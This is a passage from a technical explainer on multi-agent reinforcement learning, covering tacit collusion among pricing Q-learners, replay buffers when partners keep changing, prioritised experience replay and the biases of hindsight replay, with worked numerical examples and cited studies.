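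The programs missed these gains because they tried most price combinations too few times. As exploration faded, each pair kept returning to a few combinations, so the table entries for the others still held their starting values or reflected only a handful of tries. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest describing the outcome as a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each side's expectations are correct for what actually happens but untested for anything else.

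Like "belief" earlier, "expectations" is shorthand for what a program's value table leads it to do. A low value for a price cut may mean that the rival would retaliate, but it may also mean that the rival's price happened to be low when the program last tried the cut, or that the program has barely tried it.

### How much of the response is punishment?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran several further tests for a punishment rule in the frozen policies. When they forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, much as it did after an undercut. The policies could still contain a rule that protects high prices, although this would be an odd way for it to behave. Calvano and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that the grim-trigger strategy of economic theory, which punishes any departure forever, also punishes price increases, but they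 still found it puzzling that programs should learn this by trial and error.

The return to high prices is weaker evidence of punishment than it first appears. In 914 pairs, all 225 combinations of prices eventually led back to the same long-run price or cycle of prices, so these pairs would have returned after any disturbance. Pairs with random value tables also returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, though they took about 14 periods, compared with about 5 for trained pairs. Training also made the return more reliable and usually led to a higher price.

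The programs also played against a scripted grim-trigger rival, which began at a cooperative price and would switch permanently to the competitive price if the program undercut it. Within four periods, 77% of the programs had undercut it. Against nine scripted rivals, including some that never retaliated, the collusion index averaged 0.155.

Hand-written punishment rules worked in a table of the same size, so the programs had enough memory to represent one. However, the scripted rivals were also opponents the programs had not trained with, and the programs' failures against them show that the programs had no general rule for dealing with a punishing opponent. The programs' responses to their own partners still made a one-period price cut unprofitable. Whether that counts as genuine collusion depends partly on how many kinds of deviation a punishment has to deter.

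The gain of 17.5% is hard to reconcile with the 2020 paper by Calvano and colleagues. In about half of their runs, each program was responding optimally to the other at the prices actually charged. On average, a program earned only 0.2% less than it could have, and they concluded that even a clever opponent could gain very little. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret the earlier calculation as changing one price and then letting the program continue with its learned policy, whereas their own calculation allows a series of changes.

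Differences in training explain part of the gap. The main runs of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso had a fixed length and restarted from random prices every 10,000 periods. When they retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule and without restarts, the pattern of results held, but the average gain from the best deviation fell to 10.4%. With only five pairs, that figure is a rough estimate.

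They also varied the number of prices. They expected coordination to weaken with more prices, because the same amount of exploration would be spread over more combinations. The index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50 and 0.23 with 200. Calvano and colleagues had found a smaller decline, with a profit gain of 70% at 100 prices, possibly because their training continued until the policies stopped changing.

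### Matching moves and the timing of price changes

In spontaneous coupling, the players' estimates are misleading because the two players tend to switch actions together. Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, measured how closely the players' actions must match for this to happen. They studied bandit algorithms, which track the rewards of their own actions and have no information about a rival.

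Suppose each of two sellers earns 0.8 if both charge a high price and 0.3 if both charge a low one. If they differ, the cheaper seller earns 1 and the other 0. Let $\xi_H$ be the share of a seller's high-price rounds in which the rival also charged the high price, and $\xi_L$ the corresponding share for the low price. The seller's average reward is $0.8\,\xi_H$ for the high price and $1 - 0.7\,\xi_L$ for the low one. The high price therefore looks better when

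$$0.8\,\xi_H + 0.7\,\xi_L > 1.$$

If each seller sets its price by tossing its own coin, both shares are 0.5 and the left side is 0.75, so the low price looks better. If both shares are 0.7, the left side is 1.05 and the high price looks better, even though the low price would have earned the seller more in every round where it charged the high one. Douglas and colleagues proved that the high price never looks better if the two sellers' choices are uncorrelated.

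Random moves reduce the correlation. In the long run, pairs of algorithms that kept exploring at a constant rate never settled on the high price. Pairs whose exploration faded sometimes did, and pairs using the same deterministic algorithm always did. When algorithms explore at random for a fixed time and then commit to one price, the probability that they commit to the high price shrinks exponentially with the length of the exploration phase.

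Banchio and Mantegazza's players kept cooperating despite constant exploration, but they used a constant step size, which gives recent rounds the most weight and lets the estimates cycle. Douglas and colleagues' algorithms weight all past rewards equally, so the effect of a short run of matching moves fades. Douglas and colleagues also define collusion as both sellers permanently preferring the high price, which excludes cycles.

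Learners with memory can cooperate even if their exploration does not fade. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, simulated a prisoner's dilemma in which the players remember the previous round and never stop exploring. Under some settings, the players spent more time on cooperative strategies than on constant defection. One such strategy is win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats an action after a good result and changes it after a bad one.

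Most pricing experiments also let both firms change their prices simultaneously. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) gave each firm random update times and varied how often the two firms' updates coincided. When they never coincided, programs that could not observe their rival's price earned roughly competitive profits. A program that returned to a high price earned little because its rival was still charging a low one, so it dropped the high price before the rival could match it. In a version with only two prices, the recurring phases of joint high pricing largely stopped after the updates were switched from simultaneous to separate partway through.

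Programs that saw their rival's current price kept profits high and still punished price cuts, even when the firms never updated at the same time. When the firms updated separately, programs that saw only the rival's average price since their own last update rarely showed this punishment pattern and earned barely more than programs that set prices at random. These comparisons used only ten runs per setting.

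### From simulations to real markets

The slowness of Q-learning limits what these experiments imply for real markets. With typical settings, the 2020 programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years at one price change every five minutes. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) calls learning at this speed impractical in live markets. It also cites a finding that 27% of companies selling repricing software report that their algorithms learn by themselves, though those algorithms may not use Q-learning.

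A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but the tests with unfamiliar rivals suggest it would then coordinate poorly with a new rival until it had learned more. A program that learns faster could shorten that phase. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), programs with neural networks learned collusive strategies faster than Q-learning programs in some runs, and they started raising prices as soon as the experiment allowed.

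Competing firms may also use different kinds of software. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) paired trained Q-learners with an agent based on a language model. No pair reached a stable outcome within 1,000 rounds, either in ten runs with the Q-learner frozen or in ten with it still learning. Two patient language-model agents reached sustained high prices after an average of 195 rounds. A thousand rounds is very little time for a Q-learner to adapt, so longer runs might have ended differently.

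Studies of German petrol stations and Amazon sellers have found evidence that pricing algorithms may raise prices. Calvano and colleagues note that such studies typically cannot identify the mechanism. Market data rarely show how a rival's software would have responded to a price that nobody tried.

Conjeaud and colleagues compare their simulations with two policies on petrol prices. Since 2001, Western Australia has required petrol stations to change their prices simultaneously, once a day, and most academic studies link the rule to higher prices and tacit collusion. Germany made petrol prices easier for drivers to compare without requiring simultaneous changes, and competition increased. Both outcomes fit the simulations, but the two markets differ in many other ways, and neither policy tested how learning algorithms behave.

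## Replaying experience from partners that have since changed

As the pricing experiments showed, a program's estimates can reflect how its partner used to behave. A program with a replay buffer corrects these estimates more slowly, because it keeps training on old results along with new ones.

### Why old records become misleading

In a fixed environment, a record stays accurate however old it is. If the delivery robot once drove into a wall because of a random move, the record still gives the right reward for driving into that wall. Q-learning can use it even though the robot now acts differently.

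When a partner is learning too, the probability of each outcome also depends on what the partner does. Let $\mu_t(b \mid s)$ be the probability that the partner takes action $b$ in state $s$ at time $t$ of training. Then

$$p_t(r,s' \mid s,a) = \sum_b \mu_t(b \mid s)\; p(r,s' \mid s,a,b).$$

The last factor is fixed, but $\mu_t$ changes as the partner learns. An independent learner does not record $b$, so its estimates average over every policy the partner has had since the oldest record. For this reason the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls replay more dangerous with several learners than with one.

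In the stag hunt, choosing hare always earns 3, while choosing stag earns 4 if the partner also chooses it and 0 otherwise. Suppose the partner's rate of choosing stag rises steadily from 0 to 1 during training, and the learner tries stag equally often throughout.

| Records in the buffer | Partner's average rate of choosing stag | Estimated value of stag |
|---|---|---|
| All of training | 50% | 2 |
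| Latest half | 75% | 3 |
| Latest quarter | 87.5% | 3.5 |
| (Current partner) | 100% | 4 |

The learner hunts stag only if its buffer covers less than the most recent half of training. In practice, its attempts at stag would probably come earlier than the table assumes. If it prefers hare and tries stag only through exploration that falls steadily to zero, it makes most of its attempts while the partner is unreliable, and its estimate of stag's value from the full buffer is only 1.3.

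A shorter buffer is the simplest remedy, but it leaves fewer records to average over. *Policy as Data* (2026) analyses the same trade-off for a single agent's own past policies, where a shorter window reduces bias towards older policies but makes the estimates noisier. According to Foerster and colleagues, earlier work on deep multi-agent learning had either kept buffers short or switched replay off. They argued that these choices wasted experience and risked instability, and in 2017 they proposed two ways to keep a long buffer.

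### Weighting records by the partner's current behaviour

Their first method stores one more number with each record, the probability that the partner's policy gave to the action it took. When the training program later samples the record, it looks up how probable that action is under the partner's current policy. It then weights the squared error by the ratio of the two:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_i \frac{\mu_{\text{now}}(b_i \mid s_i)}{\mu_{\text{then}}(b_i \mid s_i)}\,\bigl[y_i - Q(s_i,a_i;\theta)\bigr]^2$$

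Here $y_i$ is the usual Q-learning target and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The ratio is the importance weight introduced earlier, applied to the partner's actions instead of the agent's own. With several partners, it is a product with one factor for each.

In the records from the middle of training, the partner chose stag half the time. The partner now always chooses stag, so a joint stag hunt gets a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 and a failed one gets 0. With these weights, the estimate becomes 4.

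The correction is exact only if every agent observes the full state. The partner's action probabilities then depend only on that state, and they are the only part of the equation that changes. If agents see only part of the state, the partner acts on its own history, and the meaning of what the learner observes can also change. Suppose the partner can call out before the hunt. Early in training it calls at random, and later it calls only when it has seen a stag. The weight corrects for how often the partner joins the hunt, but not for the early records in which the partner called and there was no stag. Foerster and colleagues knew of no tractable way to calculate these effects, so in such settings the weight is an approximation.

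Even exact weights vary widely as exploration falls. Suppose all the records in the buffer were collected when the partner preferred hare, but it now prefers stag, and its exploration rate $\varepsilon$ is the same as before.

| $\varepsilon$ | Records in which the partner chose stag | Weight of those records | Weight of the others | Variance of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 3 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
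| 0.1 | 5% | 19 | 0.05 | 17 |
| 0.02 | 1% | 99 | 0.01 | 97 |

At $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the estimate depends almost entirely on one record in a hundred. Foerster and colleagues found in their tests that, as exploration fell, most weights shrank to about $\varepsilon$ or less and few records contributed much to learning. More partners make the problem worse. If four partners have all changed in this way at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a record in which all four happened to choose stag has a weight of about 130,000.

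To limit the variance, they took a root of the product, with a degree that depended on the number of partners, and capped the weights at 2. The cap brings back some of the bias. In the row for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, stag is worth 3.8, but the unweighted buffer gives an estimate of 0.2. With the cap, the estimate is about 2.7, so the learner still prefers hare.

### Fingerprints

The second method leaves the old records unchanged and adds each record's age to the network's input. It builds on hyper Q-learning, an earlier idea in which an agent's input includes an estimate of its partners' policies. If those policies are neural networks, a full description of them would be far too large to use as input. But the learner only needs to distinguish the policies that produced the records in its buffer, and because these follow one another in a single sequence, a marker of the position in that sequence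 is enough.

Foerster and colleagues mark each record with what they call a fingerprint, made up of the training step and the exploration rate when the record was made. The network receives the fingerprint along with the agent's observation. In the stag hunt, it could learn that stag was worth 0 at the start of training, 2 halfway through and 4 at the end, and the agent would act on the last value. Every record helps fit this curve, including those that an importance weight would nearly eliminate. One drawback is that once the partners stop changing, the network has to learn the same value again for many different fingerprints.

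They tested both methods on small battles in the video game *StarCraft*, with three marines against three or five against five. Each marine on the learning team was controlled by a separate agent, which saw only the part of the map around its marine and earned reward for damage to the enemy and for the team's remaining health. The game's built-in program controlled the enemy, so only an agent's teammates changed as they learned. The exploration rate fell from 1 to 0.02 over the first 1,500 of 2,500 training episodes.

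Agents without replay did worst in every setting. Once exploration was low, their networks overfitted to the few situations the current policy produced, and an occasional random move took the agents into situations where their estimates were outdated. Agents with plain replay did better, even though replay trained each network toward a single response to all its teammates' past policies.

Further improvement depended on the type of network. With feed-forward networks, which see only the current observation, importance weights performed slightly better than plain replay, and fingerprints performed dramatically better. Using both was no better than using fingerprints alone. With recurrent networks, which carry information from earlier in the episode, neither method helped in battles with three marines, but fingerprints still helped in battles with five.

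Recurrent networks needed less help because the behaviour in an episode shows roughly when in training it took place. If the marines wander at random, the episode comes from early in training. In a test of this explanation, a simple linear model predicted the exploration rate from a recurrent network's internal state. Its predictions were reasonably accurate even when the network had trained without fingerprints, and better when it had trained with them.

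### Which fingerprint to use after training

During training, the program supplies the current step and exploration rate, but in deployment somebody has to choose which values to enter. The obvious choice is the final values from training, which make the agent respond as it would to its partners at that point. This suits a team that stays together with its policies frozen. Even such a team may stop exploring in deployment, though, and the *StarCraft* networks never trained on an exploration rate of 0.

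If the partners are new, the final values may be wrong. In the stag hunt, the final value of stag is 4. If a new partner chooses stag half the time, stag is worth only 2, which is the value the network learned for the middle of training. The agent would therefore choose correctly if it used the fingerprint from that point, but it could only find that out by watching the partner. A new partner may also behave in a way that no partner did at any stage of training, and then no fingerprint would match its behavior.

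A recurrent network can detect such evidence without a fingerprint. This could help it adapt to a clumsy partner, but it could also lead it to treat a competent partner with an unfamiliar style as a beginner. The *StarCraft* agents played only with the teammates they had trained with, so the tests do not show which effect is stronger.

Fingerprints also do not always help. In *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication*, Ahilan and Dayan (2020) gave the training step as a fingerprint to agents learning to communicate and saw no improvement. Their fingerprint omitted the exploration rate because they kept exploration constant.

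### Rewriting old messages

Their own method changes the records themselves. In their first test, a speaker sees the colour of a target but cannot move. A listener can move among five coloured landmarks but does not know which is the target. The two agents share a reward that increases as the listener gets closer to the target, and they have to invent a code.

Ahilan and Dayan mostly used MADDPG, a training method in which each agent has a critic, a network that estimates values during training from every agent's observations and actions. This removes part of the problem. In the stag hunt, the critic could learn that hunting stag together is worth 4 and hunting it alone is worth 0, and both values would stay correct even if the partner changed. But the listener in the communication task still has to learn how to act on a message, and old messages follow a code that the speaker no longer uses.

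Suppose the speaker used to send message 3 for red and now sends message 1. To train the listener on an old record, the program runs the speaker's current policy on the speaker's stored observation, red, and replaces the 3 in the listener's record with a 1. It can do this because a message changes only what the listener observes, so the landmarks, the listener's movement and the reward in the record remain valid.

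Over 20 runs, agents with plain replay reliably reached only about four of the five targets. With relabelling, they reached all five more often, and individual runs often jumped suddenly from four to five. The researchers suggest that relabelling let the listener adapt when the speaker found a better message, before the speaker unlearned it. When a quarter of messages were lost at random, relabelling still helped, as long as the program also dropped a quarter of the relabelled messages.

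When messages pass along a chain of speakers, the order in which they are rewritten matters. In another task, three speakers each knew one colour that was not the target, and they passed messages along a chain to a listener. Rewriting every message separately gave no significant improvement, because each later speaker's new message still depended on an old message from the speaker before it. When the program rewrote the messages in order, starting with the first speaker, the agents learned much faster and ended with a higher average reward.

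Relabelling also helped in a competitive task where two allies had to communicate while an adversary listened in. Whichever side used relabelling did better. The allies were supposed to encode their messages with a secret key, but with relabelling they learned to ignore the key and exploit the adversary's current behaviour instead, misleading it so well that it did worse than random guessing. A code that relies on one adversary's current behaviour may give no protection against another.

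The method requires access to the partners' policies and does not extend to ordinary actions. If a partner in an old record would now move left instead of right, everything that followed might have been different, and the program cannot determine how without running the environment again. Ahilan and Dayan note that importance weights may still be useful for such actions.

### Forgiving a partner's early mistakes

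Hysteretic learning, described earlier as a way to cope with a partner's exploration, also helps with old records. It makes smaller updates after results that are worse than expected, so a partner's early failures count for less each time the program replays them. If those updates are a tenth of the normal size, learning from the full buffer in the stag hunt gives stag a value of 3.6 instead of 2.

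Omidshafiei, Pazis and colleagues (2017) combined the rule with recurrent networks and a replay buffer in *Deep Decentralized Multi-task Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*. Their agents earned a reward of 1 only if they captured moving targets at the same moment. With two agents and one target on an eight-by-eight grid, hysteretic agents averaged 0.76 and ordinary ones 0.05.

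The agents also all replayed the same moments at the same time. Suppose two agents earn a reward for matching actions, whether both choose A or both choose B. If each samples its own records independently, one may replay mostly A and the other mostly B, and they then choose different actions. The agents only have to start from the same random seed to replay the same moments, so they don't need to communicate during training.

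Forgiving bad results makes agents too optimistic. In Omidshafiei and colleagues' tests, the agents predicted higher returns than they received. This did little harm there, but it matters when the environment causes a bad result that would happen again even with a perfect partner.

Palmer, Tuyls and colleagues (2017), in *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested such a case with two agents that had to carry an object together to one of two drop zones. The first zone always gave a reward of 0.8. The second gave 1 on 60% of deliveries and 0.4 on the rest, an average of 0.76. Hysteretic agents settled on the first zone, the better one, in only 42.5% of runs.

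A short calculation shows why. Let $\rho$ be the size of a downward step relative to an upward one. The estimate $q$ for the second zone stops moving when the two pulls balance:

$$0.6\,(1-q) = 0.4\,\rho\,(q-0.4).$$

At $\rho = 0.7$, the value used in the test, $q$ is about 0.81, just above the guaranteed 0.8. The second zone looks worse only if $\rho$ is above 0.75, but in simpler versions of the task, agents with $\rho$ above 0.7 often failed to coordinate at all. No single value of $\rho$ made agents both forgiving enough towards their partner and accurate enough about the drop zones.

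Lenient learning gets around this by letting the forgiveness fade. Each combination of state and action has a temperature $T$, which starts at 1 and falls as the agent gains experience with it. If a result is worse than expected, the agent ignores it with probability

$$l = 1 - e^{-KT},$$

where $K$ sets how slowly forgiveness fades. At $K = 2$, the agent ignores 86% of bad results at first and 18% once the temperature is down to 0.1. Palmer and colleagues stored $l$ with each record at the time of collection, so the program goes on ignoring most early failures whenever it samples them but takes later ones seriously.

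With the best settings, lenient agents chose the better zone in all 40 runs, although slower cooling made training longer. Other settings did worse, and the lowest success rates came from too little leniency and exploration. According to the survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), lenient agents have an advantage because they have become realistic by late in training, when their teammates are probably stable and competent. This assumes that leniency fades about as fast as the partners improve. Leniency also suits deployment with novices poorly, because the agent has learned to ignore the early mistakes that novices make.

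### Replay in current multi-agent training

These methods are still used, often in modified form. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* presents fingerprints as a standard remedy, and *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists changes to replay alongside shared critics and explicit models of other agents.

Recent work with importance weights mostly keeps them from exceeding a fixed limit. *Ensemble-MIX* (2025) caps the ratio for the whole team's joint action at 1. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Per-Agent Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Optimization*, argue that one weight for the whole team hides what each agent contributed, while a weight based only on the agent's own policy does not discount outdated teammates enough. Their weight for agent $i$ combines the two:

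$$c_i = \lambda \min\bigl(1,\; \rho_i \min(\eta,\, \rho_{-i})\bigr)$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the ratio of current to past probability for the agent's own action, and $\rho_{-i}$ is the same ratio for its teammates' actions together. The constant $\eta$ is slightly above 1, and $\lambda$ is a general discount. Ignoring $\lambda$, suppose the agent has not changed but its teammates are now only a twentieth as likely to take their old actions. A weight based on the agent alone would be 1, while the combined weight is 0.05. If instead the agent's own ratio is 0.5 and its teammates' is 10, a capped team weight would be 1, which does not reflect the agent's own change. The combined weight at $\eta = 1.05$ is about 0.53.

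They tested the weights with a short buffer in two difficult battles modelled on *StarCraft*, with five runs per setting.

| Training data and weights | Win rate, 5 against 6 | Win rate, 8 against 9 |
|---|---|---|
| New experience only | 8.8% | 6.1% |
| Replay, no correction | 34.5% | 74.9% |
| Replay, team weight | 44.4% | 80.8% |
| Replay, own weight | 58.6% | 83.7% |
| Replay, combined weight | 93.7% | 87.3% |

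Even uncorrected replay did far better than using each batch of experience once. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Higher Replay Ratio Empowers Sample-Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, likewise found that more updates per step of experience helped multi-agent learners. But the best correction can be sensitive to $\eta$. In the smaller battle, raising $\eta$ from 1.1 to 1.15 cut the win rate from 93.1% to 39.4%.

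How much old data to keep also depends on the learning method. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026) trained teams of language models and found that older data lowered performance on two tasks. It also tested two methods on data sampled from all of training, with less weight on older data. The method that first learned a model of the reward did best when the weights decayed fairly slowly, while the other usually did best with almost none of the old data.

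Another approach drops the large replay buffer. In *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) ran many copies of the environment in parallel and trained only on experience the current policies had just produced. In *StarCraft*-style battles, the multi-agent version outperformed QMIX, a widely used method with replay, and learned to coordinate in the hardest battles in about 10 minutes instead of an hour. It also beat a replay-based counterpart in the cooperative cooking game *Overcooked*.

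Agents without replay did worst in the 2017 *StarCraft* tests, which seems to contradict this. But those agents collected one episode at a time, so without a buffer their data had little variety. Parallel environments supply variety from current partners, but they require a fast simulator, which is not available when the partners are people or the robots are real. Gallici and colleagues also argue against large buffers because, with 20 or more agents, the stored observations can fill the memory of a typical graphics processor.

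Comparisons between whole algorithms don't settle whether replaying experience from outdated partners hurts learning. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) found both a replay-based method, QPLEX, and two on-policy methods among the most consistent on cooperative tasks. In *VolleyBots* (2025), where simulated drones play volleyball, on-policy methods completed all three cooperative tasks, while QMIX and MADDPG, which use replay, failed. The researchers saw a similar pattern in single-agent tests, so outdated partners cannot be the whole explanation.

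## Replay that favours surprising or successful experience

An agent already predicts most of the records in its replay buffer well, so replaying them changes little. Many training programs therefore replay some records more often, usually those that surprised the agent or ended in success. This speeds up learning, but it can make some outcomes seem more common than they are.

### Choosing by situation and choosing by outcome

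Let $w$ be how often the program replays a record compared with the average record. The outcome frequencies in the updates are then

$$p_{\text{update}}(r,s' \mid s,a) = \frac{w\; p(r,s' \mid s,a)}{\sum_{r,s'} w\; p(r,s' \mid s,a)}.$$

If $w$ depends only on the state and the action, it cancels out, so replaying narrow doorways more often did not bias the delivery robot's table. It does not cancel if it depends on the reward or the next state, as it did when the program replayed failures more often.

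Whether extra replay causes bias can depend on a subtle difference in which records are chosen. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests that extra replay is useful for rare events in drone networks, such as a drone running out of energy, which uniform sampling may seldom select. Extra replay of every record in which the battery was low before the drone acted would not bias tabular estimates, but extra replay of only those in which the battery then ran out would make flying on a low battery look more dangerous than it is.

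In a deterministic environment, each action in a given state has only one outcome, so selecting experience by outcome cannot distort how often that outcome follows the action. The bias arises only when outcomes are random or depend on a partner whose behaviour the agent cannot fully predict.

### Prioritised experience replay

Tom Schaul and colleagues at DeepMind set out the best-known method in *Prioritized Experience Replay*. Their motivating example is a task where an agent must choose the right action $n$ times in a row to get a reward. With $n = 16$, a buffer holding every possible attempt contains 131,070 records, only one of which has a reward. A learner that always replayed the most useful record needed exponentially fewer updates than one that sampled uniformly.

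No real program knows which record is most useful, so the method uses surprise instead. The priority $p_i$ of record $i$ is the size of its error $\delta_i$, the bracket in the Q-learning update, plus a small constant. The program samples the record with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\,a}}{\sum_k p_k^{\,a}}.$$

At $a = 0$ sampling is uniform, and at $a = 1$ it is proportional to priority. New records get the highest priority so far, and the program recalculates a record's error only when it replays that record. A second version sorts all records by error and sets each record's priority to 1 divided by its rank, which makes sampling less sensitive to extreme errors.

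Because errors depend on outcomes, this sampling introduces bias. To correct it, the program multiplies each update by

$$w_i = \left(\frac{1}{N\,P(i)}\right)^{b},$$

where $N$ is the number of records in the buffer. At $b = 1$, a record sampled five times as often as under uniform sampling gets a fifth of the weight, which cancels the bias. At $b = 0$ there is no correction.

Prioritised replay improved DQN's scores in 41 of 49 Atari games. The median score rose from 48% to 106%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%. It also roughly doubled the speed of learning when added to Double DQN, a stronger version of DQN. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same formulas to training language models.

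### The occasional gift

Suppose a partner gives the agent a gift worth 10 in one encounter out of ten and nothing in the others, so meeting the partner is worth 1 on average. Suppose also that the program samples experiences in proportion to their error ($a = 1$), without correction, and minimises the squared error, as Q-learning usually does.

The size of each update is proportional to the error, and so is the chance of sampling the record, so the error counts twice. The estimate $Q$ stops moving when

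$$0.1\,(10-Q)^2 = 0.9\,Q^2,$$

which gives $Q = 2.5$. At that point gifts make up a quarter of the updates instead of a tenth. If the agent could earn 2 by avoiding the partner, it would meet the partner anyway and lose 1 each time.

The bias favours the rarer outcome, so it can also make a good partner look worse. If the partner gives the gift in nine encounters out of ten, the estimate is 7.5 instead of 9, because the rare encounters without a gift count too much.

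For general $a$ and $b$, the exponent 2 in the equation becomes $1 + a(1-b)$. The table shows the estimate for the original partner. Schaul and colleagues used $a = 0.6$ and raised $b$ from 0.4 to 1 during training.

| $a$ | $b$ | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (uniform) | any | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.50 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 2.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.66 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.34 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1.00 |

Full correction restores the frequencies in the buffer, which may themselves be wrong. If the partner has since stopped giving gifts, the right value is 0, but the fully corrected estimate is still 1.

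Without correction, prioritised replay can make stale experience more harmful. Suppose that in the stag hunt, hare is always worth 3, stag is worth 4 if the partner also hunts it and 0 otherwise, and the partner now always hunts stag. If 10% of the learner's stag records are old failures, uniform replay values stag at 3.6. Prioritised replay samples the old failures more often because their errors are larger. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, this lowers the value of stag to 3, so the learner no longer prefers it to hare. Schaul and colleagues expected prioritisation to favour recent records, because the agent has had less time to learn from them, but this is less likely when old records contradict new ones.

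### Why programs often correct only partly

Schaul and colleagues give two main reasons for starting with a low $b$. The policy and the targets keep changing early in training, so they expected a small bias to matter little until the estimates had nearly settled. In their tests, full correction also slowed early learning, although it reduced the risk of settling too soon on a poor policy and sometimes improved final results.

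The weights also vary widely when some records are much more likely to be sampled than others. *Actor Prioritized Experience Replay* (2022) describes $b$ as a way to reduce this variance.

Raising $b$ to 1 removes the bias only if training continues long enough afterwards for the agent to relearn. Otherwise, part of the bias remains in the final policy. The early estimates also influence which partners the agent seeks out. If it avoids a partner, it can later correct its estimate of that partner only from records still in the buffer.

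### Changing the loss instead of the sampling

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020) showed in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay* that prioritised sampling has the same average effect as uniform sampling with a different loss function (the formula that converts errors into a penalty). For example, sampling a record twice as often moves the estimate as much, on average, as doubling the update from that record.

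If the original loss is the error to the power $\tau$, prioritised replay is equivalent to uniform sampling with the power

$$\tau + a - ab.$$

With a squared loss, $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, the power is 3. The average minimises a squared loss, but higher powers give extreme outcomes more influence. An absolute loss, with power 1, leads to the median. The gift example shows all four combinations:

| Loss | Uniform sampling | Sampling in proportion to error |
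|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1 | 2.5 |
| Absolute error | 0 | 1 |

So an absolute loss with proportional sampling gives the right average without any correcting weights.

DQN usually uses the Huber loss, which is squared for errors up to 1 and absolute above that, so the direction of the bias can depend on the scale of the rewards. With $a = 0.6$ and no correction, the gift worth 10 gives an estimate of about 0.59, below the true average of 1. If the gift is worth 1, all errors are in the squared range, and the estimate is 0.2, twice the true average.

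Fujimoto and colleagues used this result to design LAP, which samples records with errors below 1 uniformly and prioritises only those with larger errors, where the Huber loss is linear. They also tested PAL, which samples all records uniformly and changes the loss to produce the same average effect.

LAP and PAL performed about equally well on simulated robot tasks. On the hardest, controlling a humanoid, the base algorithm scored 6,438, standard prioritised replay scored 5,629, and LAP and PAL scored 7,856 and 8,266. The gains on the robot tasks came from the change in the loss, and prioritised sampling added little. Prioritised sampling mattered more in Atari games, where LAP beat standard prioritised replay in nine of ten games, but PAL did worse than standard prioritised replay in six.

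Fujimoto and colleagues accept some bias because, when a network's targets contain errors, a loss between squared and absolute error may be more robust than one minimized exactly at the average target.

### Surprise that never goes away

Even with full correction, prioritising by error can waste updates on noise. Once the agent's estimate for the gift-giving partner is correct, a gift still produces an error of 9 and no gift produces an error of 1, for an average of 1.8. Suppose another partner always gives 3 and the agent's estimate is still 2, an error of 1. Proportional sampling then replays the gift-giver's records more, although only the other partner's records can improve an estimate.

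Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, compare this with the noisy television that traps curious agents. They split the agent's uncertainty into a part that learning can reduce and a part due to randomness. They give an experience higher priority when the ratio of reducible to random uncertainty is higher. They estimate both parts by training several networks that each predict a range of possible returns. Disagreement between the networks suggests there is more to learn, while a wide range on which they agree suggests randomness.

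The method did better than standard prioritised replay on 57 Atari games, and it also showed advantages in a simple choice task and a noisy gridworld. Prioritising only by uncertainty about a state and action would not bias tabular value estimates, because that uncertainty does not depend on the sampled outcome. But the method's uncertainty estimate also includes the distance to the update's target, which does depend on the outcome, so weights that correct for the sampling are still relevant.

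Schaul and colleagues had considered a different solution in 2015, which gives priority to records whose error has changed since their last replay. It is similar to the learning-progress bonus for exploration. In early tests it did no better than prioritising by the error itself, possibly because their games had little randomness.

*Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* (2026) points out that tiny changes in an observation or action can also shift value estimates a lot when inputs are continuous and high-dimensional, even for records the agent has learned well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds that large errors may come from corrupted data or from situations the network is too simple to represent. Priorities can also go out of date, because the program recalculates a record's priority only when it samples that record again. With $b = 1$, outdated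 priorities waste updates but do not bias the average, because the weight uses the record's actual sampling probability.

### Turning failures into successes

Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced hindsight experience replay in 2017 for agents that have to reach many goals. If a robot aims for one place and ends up at another, the program copies the record and changes the goal to the place the robot reached. The failed attempt then counts as a success, so the agent gets useful feedback even if it almost never reaches its original goal. Programs typically change the goal in four out of five samples, or eight out of nine.

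Choosing the new goal to match the outcome causes a problem when the outcome depends on luck. Suppose a robot delivers parcels to ten rooms. It can carry a parcel itself, which takes six steps and always works, or hand it to a courier who immediately leaves it in a random room. The courier picks the right room 10% of the time. If the program changes the goal in four out of five samples, all of those samples count as successes, and so do a tenth of the rest, so the courier seems to succeed 82% of the time. With a reward of 1 and a discount rate of 0.9, carrying the parcel is worth 0.59 and using the courier seems to be worth 0.82, so the robot gives every parcel to the courier.

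Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, proved that a similar error occurs in any finite environment after adding an action that moves the agent to a random state and freezes it there. Hindsight replay overestimates the value of this action for every goal. In their experiment, the agent learned to choose it every time.

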